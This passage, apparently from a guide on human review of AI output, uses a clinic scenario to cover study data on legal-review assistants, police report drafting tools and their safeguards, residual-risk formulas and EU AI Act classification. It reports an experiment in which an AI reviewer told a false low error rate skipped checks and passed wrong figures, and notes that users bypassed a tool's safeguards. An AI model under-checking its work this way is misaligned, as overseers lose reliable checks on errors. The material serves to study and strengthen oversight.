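| What the student had to establish | Student alone | Student with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the last payment, and whether the claim came in time | 78 | 88 | 87 | 34 |
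| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 95 | 94 | 30 |
| Debtor's last known address | 85 | 92 | 89 | 31 |
| Who has owned the debt since | 88 | 93 | 92 | 18 |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95 | 98 | 96 | 7 |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97 | 99 | 98 | 30 |
| Amount requested no higher than in the complaint | 90 | 91 | 93 | 24 |

Only the first three gains in accuracy were statistically significant, and all three were on requirements that make the reviewer search many pages for one fact. The assistant saved less time on the ownership of the debt, which takes more reasoning, and on the debtor's agreement, which is in a predictable place. Both of those savings could be due to chance. Accuracy improved least on the last requirement, where students with the assistant did slightly worse than the assistant alone.

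Much of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms. By the paper's precision and recall figures, students working alone rejected about 71 of 204 case reviews over the date of the last payment, only 29 of them correctly. With the assistant, they rejected about 54, 31 of them correctly. So they found only two more real defects but wrongly rejected about 19 fewer good cases.

The pattern reversed for the last requirement. Students alone caught 11 of 18 excessive requests, while students with the assistant caught 17. Those with the assistant also rejected a few more valid requests, so accuracy hardly changed. This may be the most valuable result in the study for a defendant who would otherwise have to pay too much, but it is fragile. The paper attributes the change to only one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same files.

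The students overruled most of the assistant's mistakes, but on nearly every requirement they accepted a few that students working alone would have avoided.

In the clinic, a nurse has to check the words the router extracts, but Worledge and colleagues used extracted words to show a reviewer where to look in a long file. Confirming that a date is on page 2 takes much less time than finding it among 55 pages. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students. AI highlighting of legal complaints cut their working time by 30 percent without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries brought no benefit.

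But the Default Assistant also recommends an answer, so it isn't purely extractive. The researchers didn't test a version that shows only the quotes, or one that holds back the recommendation until the reviewer has decided. Either might lead people to accept fewer mistakes, though it would probably save less time.

Omissions also do less harm in this task than in the clinic. The law requires evidence to be present, so if the assistant misses the relevant page, it reports that the requirement isn't satisfied, which gives a person a reason to check. Nothing prompts anyone to check if the clinic's software misses "dizzy". The clinic could get closer to the court's arrangement by using a fixed list of items for each message, such as "new medicine" and "new symptom". The screen would show the patient's own words or "nothing found" next to each item, and the clinician would have to confirm each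 result.

A list may be useful even without AI. The unassisted students, who worked through an explicit list of requirements, rejected 73 percent of the case reviews with a major defect. The court, which doesn't use such a list as standard practice, had rejected none of the requests in a random sample of more than 90, although six had a major defect. The students also had more time than court staff, so it's unclear how much of the difference the list explains.

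The clinic should also treat blank items as unanswered. In the experiment, when the ten minutes ran out, the website marked every requirement the student hadn't reached as satisfied. That may be acceptable in a study, but in a clinic it would approve requirements that the reviewer hadn't had time to check.

### Time and volume

The court's research attorneys have on average four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. To check the seven requirements in the study, the students needed about 5.8 minutes per case alone and 4.3 minutes with the assistant (the average time per requirement multiplied by seven). The research assistants who established the right answers took 14.1 minutes. At that pace, 30,000 requests a year would take about 7,000 hours, compared with 2,000 at four minutes per case.

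More time doesn't help if reviewers don't use it. In the second wave of the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, few participants spent more than 20 minutes on a question, although they were allowed to and earned money for correct answers. The number of reports someone reviews may matter more. According to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, expects officers to check their first few AI reports against every note and recording, then check less after dozens of good ones. He had no measurements of this risk, but his account fits the evidence on rare errors.

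The clinic should limit the number of drafts each reviewer checks per hour to the pace at which reviewers still caught planted errors in its own test. If there aren't enough clinicians to keep to that limit, the clinic should draft fewer replies.

It should also time the whole task, corrections included, because review can take as much time as the tool saves. Stanley cites a randomised trial in one police department in which officers with AI drafts didn't finish their reports any faster. Even extraction can be slow to check. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, spent seven months testing Form One, an Axon tool that fills in names and number plates from body-camera recordings. One officer complained that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes because of the errors, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*. Axon replied that the tool was still in early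 access. An officer who has just read a number plate can type it faster than he can check and correct the tool's version.

### Which cases go to a second person

A second reviewer roughly doubles the cost of review but tends to miss the same errors as the first. In the test that gave 20 physicians faulty drafts, 15 missed the error in the reply about the child with ketoacidosis. If two of the 20, chosen at random, had reviewed that reply independently, both would have missed the error 55 percent of the time (15/20 × 14/19).

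Even careful people disagree. In the default judgments study, two trained research assistants agreed on the date of the last payment in only 88 percent of cases, so the researchers added a third. Three readings of 14 minutes each would take 42 minutes per case, more than ten times as long as the court has.

So the clinic has to choose which drafts to send to a second clinician. It could send a draft when the first clinician's own note disagrees with it, when the first clinician is unsure, or when the message belongs to a category in which reviewers missed many planted errors. A second model could also help select drafts. The second clinician should get the message without the first clinician's decision, which would otherwise be one more suggestion to agree with.

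The second person also needs enough information to recognize an error. Police in Gilbert, Arizona, have a supervisor approve each AI-drafted report for accuracy, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. A supervisor who wasn't at the incident and doesn't watch the recording can notice that a report contradicts itself, but can't tell whether a threat it describes was invented.

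### Fields to fill in and planted errors

Draft One has several features meant to make officers read what they sign. One is the bracketed field, a gap that Axon instructs the model to leave wherever a detail seems to be needed but is missing. The software blocks the report until the brackets are gone. Axon calls these fields both a proofreading safeguard and a way to reduce fabrication. In a demonstration that Westword (2025) attended, each paragraph of a report on a stolen car ended with one, such as a request to describe the car park.

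The digital rights group EFF (2025) points out that officers can delete the fields they are meant to fill in. The software doesn't check whether they have written anything instead. A field is more useful if the reviewer can only fill it in by reading the source. The clinic could ask the reviewer which new medicine the patient mentions and when she started it, then compare the answers with the message.

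Such fields should take the same effort whether the reviewer approves the draft or corrects it. If clinicians have to explain every correction but can approve with one click, the clinic is encouraging approval, as happened in the emissions experiment.

Police departments can also have Draft One insert deliberate errors. Axon's example is a spy network made up of trained squirrels. The officer doesn't see these sentences in the preview, only after placing the draft in the report, and can't submit the report until they are removed. According to Stanley, Axon's chief executive conceded that most departments said they wouldn't use the feature.

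An officer can spot the squirrels without having been at the scene or watched the recording, so removing them shows only that he has skimmed the text. Reviewers seem to catch absurd errors even without this training. In *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*, Sims describes a report from Heber City, Utah, in which Draft One wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The officer editing the report noticed the error. If planted errors had been switched on, he might have taken the frog for one of them and deleted it without wondering whether anything else from the film had ended up in the report.

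A department also learns little from these errors, because the log entries that Axon lists record when an officer requested a draft and when he signed, but not whether he at first overlooked an error such as the squirrel.

The clinic would learn more from planted errors that resembled the model's real ones. In the live inbox, the software could put a false reassurance about dizziness into one draft in fifty, block that draft from being sent and point out the error right after the review. With 100 drafts a day, the clinic would have the 100 test results it needs in 50 working days. Faulty drafts would also be more common, which might keep reviewers alert, although none of the sources on Draft One measures this effect. The drawbacks are the time spent on fake errors, some resentment and the risk that the block fails. EFF reports that a bug in Draft One allowed officers to get around its safeguards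 at least three times.

Departments can also require officers to change 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the words in a draft. Moving or deleting words counts as a change, so an officer can meet the target without correcting anything. If the draft is already accurate, the officer has to alter true sentences to meet it. As in the patient message simulation, the amount of editing is a poor sign of careful review.

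Microsoft's *Notion*, a page of design advice, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that developers should test them with the system's actual users. In the second confirmation bias experiment, for example, the research questions made no difference or even did harm. The clinic should therefore repeat its test with planted errors after each change to the review, and drop any step that takes time without raising the detection rate.

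### The objection that review mainly shifts blame

Before an officer can submit an AI-drafted report, he has to type his name under a statement that says, by default, that he has reviewed the report in detail, believes it to be accurate and is willing to testify to it. Axon's log records this as signing a "liability disclosure". Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes a company statement that officers "remain fully responsible for the content". Atstupenas told the police chiefs that the officer, not the software, is the one who testifies.

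One objection is that this kind of review does more to assign blame than to find errors. The organisation chooses the tool and the workload and keeps the savings, while the reviewer is held responsible for sentences he didn't write. If reviewers miss two thirds of the errors in a test, the organisation knows that some reviewers will sign something false.

Reviewers should be held responsible only for errors that they had a fair chance of finding. Someone has to answer to the person harmed, and a named reviewer who can stop a reply is better than nobody. But an attorney with four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements doesn't have a fair chance with every case, whether or not a model is involved. Whoever set the workload is responsible for the errors that an attorney can't find in that time.

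EFF also worries that an officer who lies in a report could blame the AI for the false sentence. For a long time, nobody could have proved him wrong, because Draft One didn't keep its original drafts. An Axon manager said this was deliberate, to spare customers "disclosure headaches". In response to new laws, Axon has since added an option to keep the originals, but it is off by default.

A signature may not satisfy the people who rely on the report either. In the Gilbert case, the officer had signed the standard statement, but a court commissioner gave the evidence limited weight because he couldn't tell how much the AI had contributed. A record of the draft and the reviewer's changes would have helped him, and it would also show whether an error came from the model or the reviewer. Reviewers may dislike this record because it also exposes their own mistakes, but without it they can't show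 that an error wasn't theirs.

Another response is to give the reviewer less to vouch for. If an officer dictates his own account and software transcribes it, he is still responsible for the report, but the observations in it are his own.

The objection is convincing when the review is only a signature and a rule that the reviewer is responsible. It is much weaker when reviewers have the source, enough time and the authority to refuse, and when the organisation has measured what they catch. Once it has measured this, the organisation is also responsible for what they miss. If the clinic's test shows that three quarters of its clinicians miss a false reassurance about dizziness, the clinic can't reasonably blame the next clinician who misses one, and it should stop using AI to draft replies to such messages until the review catches more.

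## Step 5: Calculate the risk that remains and compare designs

Once the clinic knows how often the model errs and how many of those errors its reviewers catch, it can estimate the *residual risk*, the expected harm left after the scope limits and the review have done their work:

residual risk = volume × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × average harm per error that gets through

Volume is the number of outputs in a period, and the error rate is the share of those outputs that contain an error before review. The clinic can express harm in any unit that lets it compare errors, such as minutes of a nurse's time or points that its doctors assign to each harm on the list.

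Research on human review commonly uses this formula without volume and harm. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a paper on paying people to check AI output, is one example. Some calculations leave out the detection rate. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) estimates how many faulty segments remain in a translation, assuming that reviewers correct every error in the segments they read. If a clinician reviewed every draft from a drafting tool, that assumption would give a residual risk of zero.

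### What the formula assumes

The formula uses averages, whereas the version at the start summed over kinds of error. This works only if the clinic averages the harm over the errors that get through, since reviewers may catch minor errors more easily. Suppose 480 drafts contain a minor error with a harm of 1, and 20 contain a severe error with a harm of 100. Reviewers catch half of the minor errors and a quarter of the severe ones, so 240 and 15 get through, with a total harm of 1,740. Using the average harm of all 500 errors would have given 1,265. It is safer to calculate the harm separately for each kind of error and add the results.

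The formula also assumes that each output has at most one error and that reviewers add none. If reviewers introduce errors into correct drafts, as in the invented review table, the clinic has to add those errors as a separate term.

When several checks run in sequence, each detection rate must refer to the errors that the earlier checks missed. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) calculates the risk of accepting a wrong result this way, multiplying the chance that the draft is wrong by the chance that a wrong draft passes the automatic checks, and then by the chance that a second model accepts a wrong draft that has passed them. Multiplying rates that were measured separately could make the calculated risk far too low. In the emissions experiment, for example, people were best at catching slips that software can also find. If an automatic check already removes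 those slips, the clinic should use the reviewers' lower detection rate for the remaining errors.

### Cases that are hard for both

For the same reason, the clinic has to measure how often reviewers catch the model's own errors. A reviewer who answers most messages correctly may still fail on the ones the model gets wrong.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 416 online raters and 3,957 questions, on tasks such as checking facts and recognising unsafe plans. At least three raters answered each question without help, and the researchers took the most common answer, which was right for 62.5 percent of all questions but only 36.7 percent of those that Anthropic's Sonnet model had got wrong. When raters could choose from three answers supplied by the model, the share fell to 20.6 percent. The comparison between assisted and unassisted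 raters is observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the fall.

If a model makes 500 errors, about 188 would remain at a detection rate of 62.5 percent, about 317 at 36.7 percent, and about 397 at 20.6 percent.

The problem is older than language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programming teams worked independently but still made correlated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee attributed such results to inputs that are hard for everyone. In the clinic, such an input might be a patient's long complaint about parking that mentions her dizziness once, near the end.

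### The clinic's two designs in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The clinic receives 10,000 messages a year. The drafting tool and the keyword router each make an error in 5 percent of them, or 500 errors each. Clinicians detect 30 percent of the errors in drafts, so 350 get through. A nurse who sees the keywords beside the message detects 80 percent of the router's errors, so 100 get through.

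An error in a reply does three times as much harm as an error in keyword extraction. If one extraction error counts as one unit of harm, the residual risk is 350 × 3 = 1,050 units for drafting and 100 for extraction.

The *break-even detection rate* is the rate at which drafting would be as safe as extraction:

break-even rate = 1 − (errors that extraction lets through × harm of each) / (all drafting errors × harm of each)

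Here the rate is 1 − 100 / (500 × 3), or about 93 percent, almost three times the rate physicians reached in the portal simulation.

The clinic should then change one input at a time. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation about American food benefits, the researchers did this by setting the AI's detection of errors to 60, 80 and 100 percent while people corrected 80 percent of the errors it flagged, and then the other way round. They point out that even perfect detection doesn't reveal types of error that the AI can't detect at all. For the clinic, the results look like this:

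| Change to the invented figures | Risk of drafting | Risk of extraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,050 | 100 |
| Twice as many messages | 2,100 | 200 |
| Clinicians detect 60 percent of drafting errors | 600 | 100 |
| A drafting error does no more harm than an extraction error | 350 | 100 |
| Only 1 percent of drafts contain an error | 210 | 100 |
| 27 percent of extractions contain an error | 1,050 | 540 |
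| Nobody reviews the extractions | 1,050 | 500 |
| 27 percent contain an error and nobody reviews them | 1,050 | 2,700 |

An error rate of 27 percent is realistic for some extraction tasks. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, reports a mean accuracy of 72.93 percent for data that AI extracted from published research. About a quarter of the extracted cost data was wrong.

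Extraction can also be riskier than drafting without such a high error rate. If 2 percent of drafts contain an error and clinicians detect 60 percent of those errors, drafting has a risk of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 3 = 240. A router with an error rate of 5 percent and no reviewer has a risk of 500. This design is close to the original keyword router, which files each message before anyone reads it.

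If both designs handle the same messages, volume doesn't change which one is safer, but it does change how many patients get hurt. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. The clinic could have the same problem if faster replies encourage patients to write more often.

The inputs are also uncertain. If the clinic had based its 30 percent estimate on 6 errors caught in 20 faulty drafts, the confidence interval would be about 15 to 52 percent, which puts the risk of drafting between about 720 and 1,280. Extraction would still be safer at either end. If the safer design changed within that range, the clinic would need a larger test before choosing.

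### A better model with the same risk

Suppose that a new model halves the drafting tool's error rate from 5 to 2.5 percent, but reviewers come to trust it and their detection rate falls from 60 to 20 percent:

- Old model: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 200 errors get through.
- New model: 10,000 × 0.025 × 0.8 = 200 errors get through.

The clinic is no safer than before. This effect has a limit, because if the new model's error rate were below 2 percent, fewer than 200 errors would get through even if nobody reviewed its drafts. That comparison holds only if the remaining errors are no more harmful than the old ones.

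Whether detection falls so far depends partly on what reviewers gain from checking. Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that firms must pay more to keep reviewers vigilant as AI becomes more reliable. A firm may therefore rationally prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of getting people to check at all grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. This is because someone who never checks earns almost as much as someone who does.

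These are economic models of workers who respond to pay, but bonuses made no clear difference in the experiments on emissions figures and confirmation bias. In any case, a clinic that wants to reward careful review should count the planted errors each person catches, since the accuracy of the final replies will look good whether or not people review carefully.

### How much checking is worth its time

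Reviewers also have to decide how long to spend on each review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, October 2026) models this decision.

In the model, a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

s = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error. The share of drafts that go out with an error is q × (1 − s), the error rate times one minus the detection rate. An error takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and uses up c minutes later on if she doesn't.

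Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. The longer the reviewer has looked without success, the less the next minute is worth. A reviewer who knows q should therefore stop when the probability of a remaining error has fallen to:

q† = κ / (c − R)

Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, so q† is 0.85 percent. If the model errs in 5 percent of drafts, the reviewer should check each draft for 8.9 minutes and will find 83 percent of the errors. If it errs in 2.5 percent, she should check for 5.4 minutes and will find 66 percent. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error. The better model saves three and a half minutes per draft but doesn't make the replies safer, even though this reviewer is neither careless nor too trusting.

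Fewer errors would get through if they were easier to find. If the clinic halved κ, for example by highlighting the relevant line of the patient's record, q† would fall to 0.42 percent. A model with an error rate below q† would also improve safety, and the reviewer should then stop checking.

Reviewers who trust the model too much do worse. Suppose the real error rate is above 8.5 percent, but a reviewer believes it is a tenth of its true value. She saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets ten times as many errors through, and once the time lost later to those errors is included, she loses 33.5 minutes overall. If she overestimates the error rate by the same factor, she loses only 7 minutes. The exact numbers depend on the formula for s, but Lijo proves that too much trust never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors, whatever the shape of the detection curve.

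Before an organisation can safely stop reviewing drafts, it has to know that the error rate is low enough. If it checks n drafts and finds no errors, it can claim only that the error rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.85 percent takes 352 error-free drafts of the same kind.

### An AI reviewer that expected few errors

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It received short draft briefs, each with nine figures taken from the accounts of three companies. Each draft was either correct or had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time, so it could check all nine figures with nine lookups. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so a full check is worthwhile when more than 4.5 percent of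 drafts contain an error.

When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. At 2 percent, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 10 percent and above, it always checked every line. It rarely checked only some of the lines, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase in checking.

In the main comparison, 30 percent of the 40 drafts were faulty. When the prompt gave the reviewer the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the prompt wrongly put the rate at 3 percent, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values set in the prompt, the false rate saved 21 minutes of lookups per draft but led to errors equivalent to 135 minutes per draft.

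Warning the AI to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't help much; 17.5 percent of briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI described the 3 percent claim as unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the figure.

This was a small test of one reviewer model on one task, with planted errors and the costs written into the prompt. Lijo is an independent researcher who prepared the paper with extensive help from Claude, and a Claude model also wrote the drafts used in the test. He says the results are not direct evidence about people. They still give the clinic a reason to leave a supplier's reassuring error rate out of an AI reviewer's prompt. The clinic could require the reviewer to check every item, so that the amount of checking no longer depends on the expected error rate.

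### What AI reviewers miss

Even an AI reviewer that checks everything can overlook what a draft leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was intact, and the other lacked a fact or contained an added or altered one. Guessing would give the flawed note the lower score 50 percent of the time. Eight AI reviewer designs did so 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when one was missing.

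Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves no text for the model to check. They had more success when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version found 36.9 percent of the flawed notes with 6.2 percent false alarms, and another found 24.6 percent with 2.7 percent false alarms. Both versions missed most omissions. People don't seem to have the same weakness. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

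The same gap appears outside medicine. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and together the systems found 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions of information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how many the systems raised while finding the 93 errors.

Combining several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes the same trend. In *Do Large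 Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

Litvak's systems did better together because he counted an error as found if any one of them reported it. But acting on every report also means dealing with the false ones. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), only about a quarter of the reported errors were real, whether the model that wrote the text or a different one reviewed it.

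Combining an AI reviewer with ordinary software rules seems more useful. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that a rule-based checker caught 71 percent of planted faults, a majority of AI reviewers caught 87 percent, and the two together caught 97 percent. The gain was much smaller in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), where the AI agents made the errors themselves. High-severity errors occurred in 19.4 percent of runs with limited permissions alone, 16.7 percent with added rules, and 13.2 percent with rules and an AI checker. The tasks differ, but a clinic that used the 97 percent figure in its risk calculation could badly underestimate the risk that remains in its own drafts.

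If rules and an AI checker removed 32 percent of the 500 drafting errors, as they did in radiology, 340 would reach the clinicians. If the clinicians caught 30 percent of those, 238 would get through. But their detection rate might fall to 10 percent if the remaining errors were harder to find or if clinicians relied on the AI checker. Then 306 errors would get through, not many fewer than the 350 without any AI checker.

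### The time that review takes

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a condition for when review is worth its cost. If reviewers add no errors, it comes down to this:

error rate × detection rate × harm of an error > cost of one review

Suppose the clinic needs 3 minutes to review a draft and half a minute to check keywords against a message. Reviewing 10,000 drafts takes 500 hours and removes 150 errors, or 200 minutes per error. Checking 10,000 sets of keywords takes 83 hours and removes 400 errors, or 12.5 minutes per error.

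Two hundred minutes of review is reasonable for stopping advice that could put a patient in hospital, but it is a long time to spend correcting the clinic's opening hours. The clinic can therefore set a different level of review for each category of message, or stop using AI to draft a category where review takes too much time.

### What the clinic gives up by narrowing

With the keyword router, the nurse still writes the reply. Suppose that drafting, including review, takes one minute less per message. If the clinic chooses extraction, it gives up 10,000 minutes (167 hours) a year and avoids 950 units of harm. Drafting is the better choice only if a unit of harm is equivalent to less than 10.5 minutes of work, or about 32 minutes for each drafting error. Phoning a patient who has stopped her tablets and then seeing her at a new appointment could easily take longer.

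Lijo calls such a figure the break-even defect cost and calculates it for a published experiment with management consultants. On a task chosen because the AI handled it badly, consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time, while those without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Using the AI saved time overall only if someone could later find and fix a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

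The time saved by drafting may also be smaller than clinicians think. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that measured savings in live pilots were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden. The Dartmouth results, in which clinicians could keep little of each draft, suggest that editing may take back much of the time saved. The clinic loses very little by narrowing the task if drafting saves no time, but if it does save time, the clinic should count the harm to patients who would wait longer for an answer without the drafts.

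### How often people err without AI

People also make mistakes when they do the same work without AI, but the calculation so far has treated every error as one the clinic could avoid by not using AI.

The best figures come from data extraction for medical reviews. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-assisted and human-only extraction in six ongoing reviews, with 9,341 data items from 63 studies. When a person checked what a Claude model had extracted, 9.0 percent of items were wrong, compared with 11.0 percent when people did all the work. Major errors made up 2.5 and 2.7 percent of items, respectively. Missing items were the most common error in both methods. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

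These were older models, and *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a plan for a similar comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two smaller tests also found no loss of accuracy. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers were right 80 percent of the time without AI and 85 percent with it, and AI made them about a quarter faster. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, accuracy was 100 percent with and without AI, and the time saved could have been due to chance.

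There is much less evidence on replies to patients. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers about medicines, found errors in both physicians' and ChatGPT's answers, but it gives selected examples instead of a count. The clinic would have to measure its own error rate.

That rate affects the choice of design because, with the keyword router, a nurse writes every reply without AI. If she makes an error in 1 percent of replies, and each error does as much harm as a drafting error, the risk of the extraction design rises from 100 to 100 + 10,000 × 0.01 × 3 = 400. Drafting, at 1,050, is still much riskier. But at an error rate of 5 percent, the extraction design has a risk of 1,600, and drafting is safer. The two risks are equal at an error rate of about 3.2 percent, assuming that clinicians who review drafts add no errors.

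The clinicians who answered the test messages without drafts can supply this figure. They should also answer a random sample of ordinary messages, because the clinic chose the test messages for their difficulty, and an error rate based on those alone would make drafting look safer than it is.

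## Step 6: Check how the rules treat the task and the reviewer

The clinic can't choose based on its risk figures alone, because some of the rules that apply to it don't depend on them. Some rules base an organisation's duties on what the software does, regardless of who checks the result, while others can remove a duty if a person checks the output properly. The European Union has rules of both kinds, in one case within the same law.

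### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its most extensive duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can fall into this class because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, public benefits, border control and the courts.

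Whether Annex III covers a system depends on its *intended purpose*, the use for which the provider (usually the company that developed it) presents the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May 2026, explain how the Commission reads these rules. A final version is due by the end of the year, but the Commission had apparently not adopted one by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

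The European Commission looks at the instructions, terms of service, advertising and technical documentation together, so a provider can't set the purpose with a single sentence in its contract. If a provider's sales video shows its writing assistant ranking job applicants, a clause that forbids use in recruitment won't keep the assistant out of the high-risk class.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable under an amending law of July 2026. The high-risk duties apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready, so an organisation shouldn't count on another delay. A system put on the market before its date has to meet the duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities have to comply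 by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Four exemptions for limited tasks

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider can exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk class if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples come from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Could qualify | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by grade level | Scoring documents or labelling them "useful" |
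| Improving the result of completed human work | Proofreading a judgment that a judge has written | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing finished benefit checks with earlier ones | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

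The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Under all four, the software shouldn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. Beyond these conditions and the rule on profiling, there is no further test of how risky the system is, so a system that meets a condition may be exempt even though some risk remains. The clinic's estimate of residual risk, whether high or low, is therefore not part of the assessment.

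Procedural and preparatory tasks overlap, but preparatory work has to come before the assessment starts, while a narrow procedural task can also take place during it.

The exemption on completed human work depends on who writes first. Using software to correct the spelling in a reply the clinician has written fits the exemption. If the software writes the reply and the clinician corrects it, the final text may be identical, but there was no finished human work for the software to improve. The exemption therefore favours Stanley's arrangement for police reports, in which software only tidies the officer's own account.

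Human review appears in the wording of only one condition, the one on patterns in past decisions. Software may flag a decision that departs from earlier ones, but an official may change that decision only after "proper" review. The Commission takes this to mean that the official considers everything that went into the original assessment as well as the software's finding. The software also has to explain the discrepancy. This exemption covers only checks on decisions that people have already made, so a provider whose software writes the first draft can't rely on it.

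A provider loses all four exemptions if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or behaviour. Sorting people by age or sex isn't necessarily profiling, but drawing conclusions about them is. In the Commission's example, an employer uses software to look for inconsistent hiring decisions before a recruitment round ends. Pattern detection could qualify for an exemption, but this software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk.

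According to the draft, the provider of an exempt system must still document its intended purpose, why Annex III would cover it, which exemption applies, and why it doesn't profile anyone. The provider must do this before launch and register the system in an EU database, where a buyer can look it up. Authorities can ask for the assessment at any time, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the duties.

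### Why adding a reviewer doesn't change the class

According to the Commission, having a person approve every output doesn't by itself keep software from being high-risk. The system's intended purpose decides whether Annex III covers it, and a reviewer doesn't change that purpose. The provider can cite the reviewer's role only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

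The Act instead requires human review once a system is high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. An organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to what the clinic decided about its own reviewers.

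Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, and making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much. In the 2025 diagnosis trial, physicians who had AI training still did worse when given faulty advice. The clinic could meet the wording of Article 14 with reviewers who miss most errors, so it would still need to test how many errors its reviewers catch.

### The visa file

The Commission's main example of a narrow procedural task comes from border control. Officials use software on the files of people who apply for visas. The software could be exempt if it only does the following:

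- scans each file and converts the documents into text for indexing;
- puts them into fixed folders, such as "identity documents", "travel itinerary", "supporting evidence" and "translations";
- marks exact duplicates.

The software must not filter out or hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, label them "useful" or "less useful", suggest next steps or assess credibility. The Commission would probably also allow software to flag incomplete forms so the office can send them back to the applicant.

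An application file might contain a passport, a hotel booking, a bank statement and two letters from an employer. Software that files the bank statement under "supporting evidence" stays within the exemption. If it moves the statement to the top because money seems to be the application's weak point, it has evaluated the evidence and loses the exemption, even if the official reads all five documents and would reach the same decision either way.

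The employer's letters show why the Commission limits the software to exact duplicates. If both copies are identical, the official loses no information when the software marks the second one. But if the second letter gives a later date and a higher salary, software that hides it as a near-duplicate hides evidence. The official can disagree with a bad ranking, but can't easily notice that a letter is missing.

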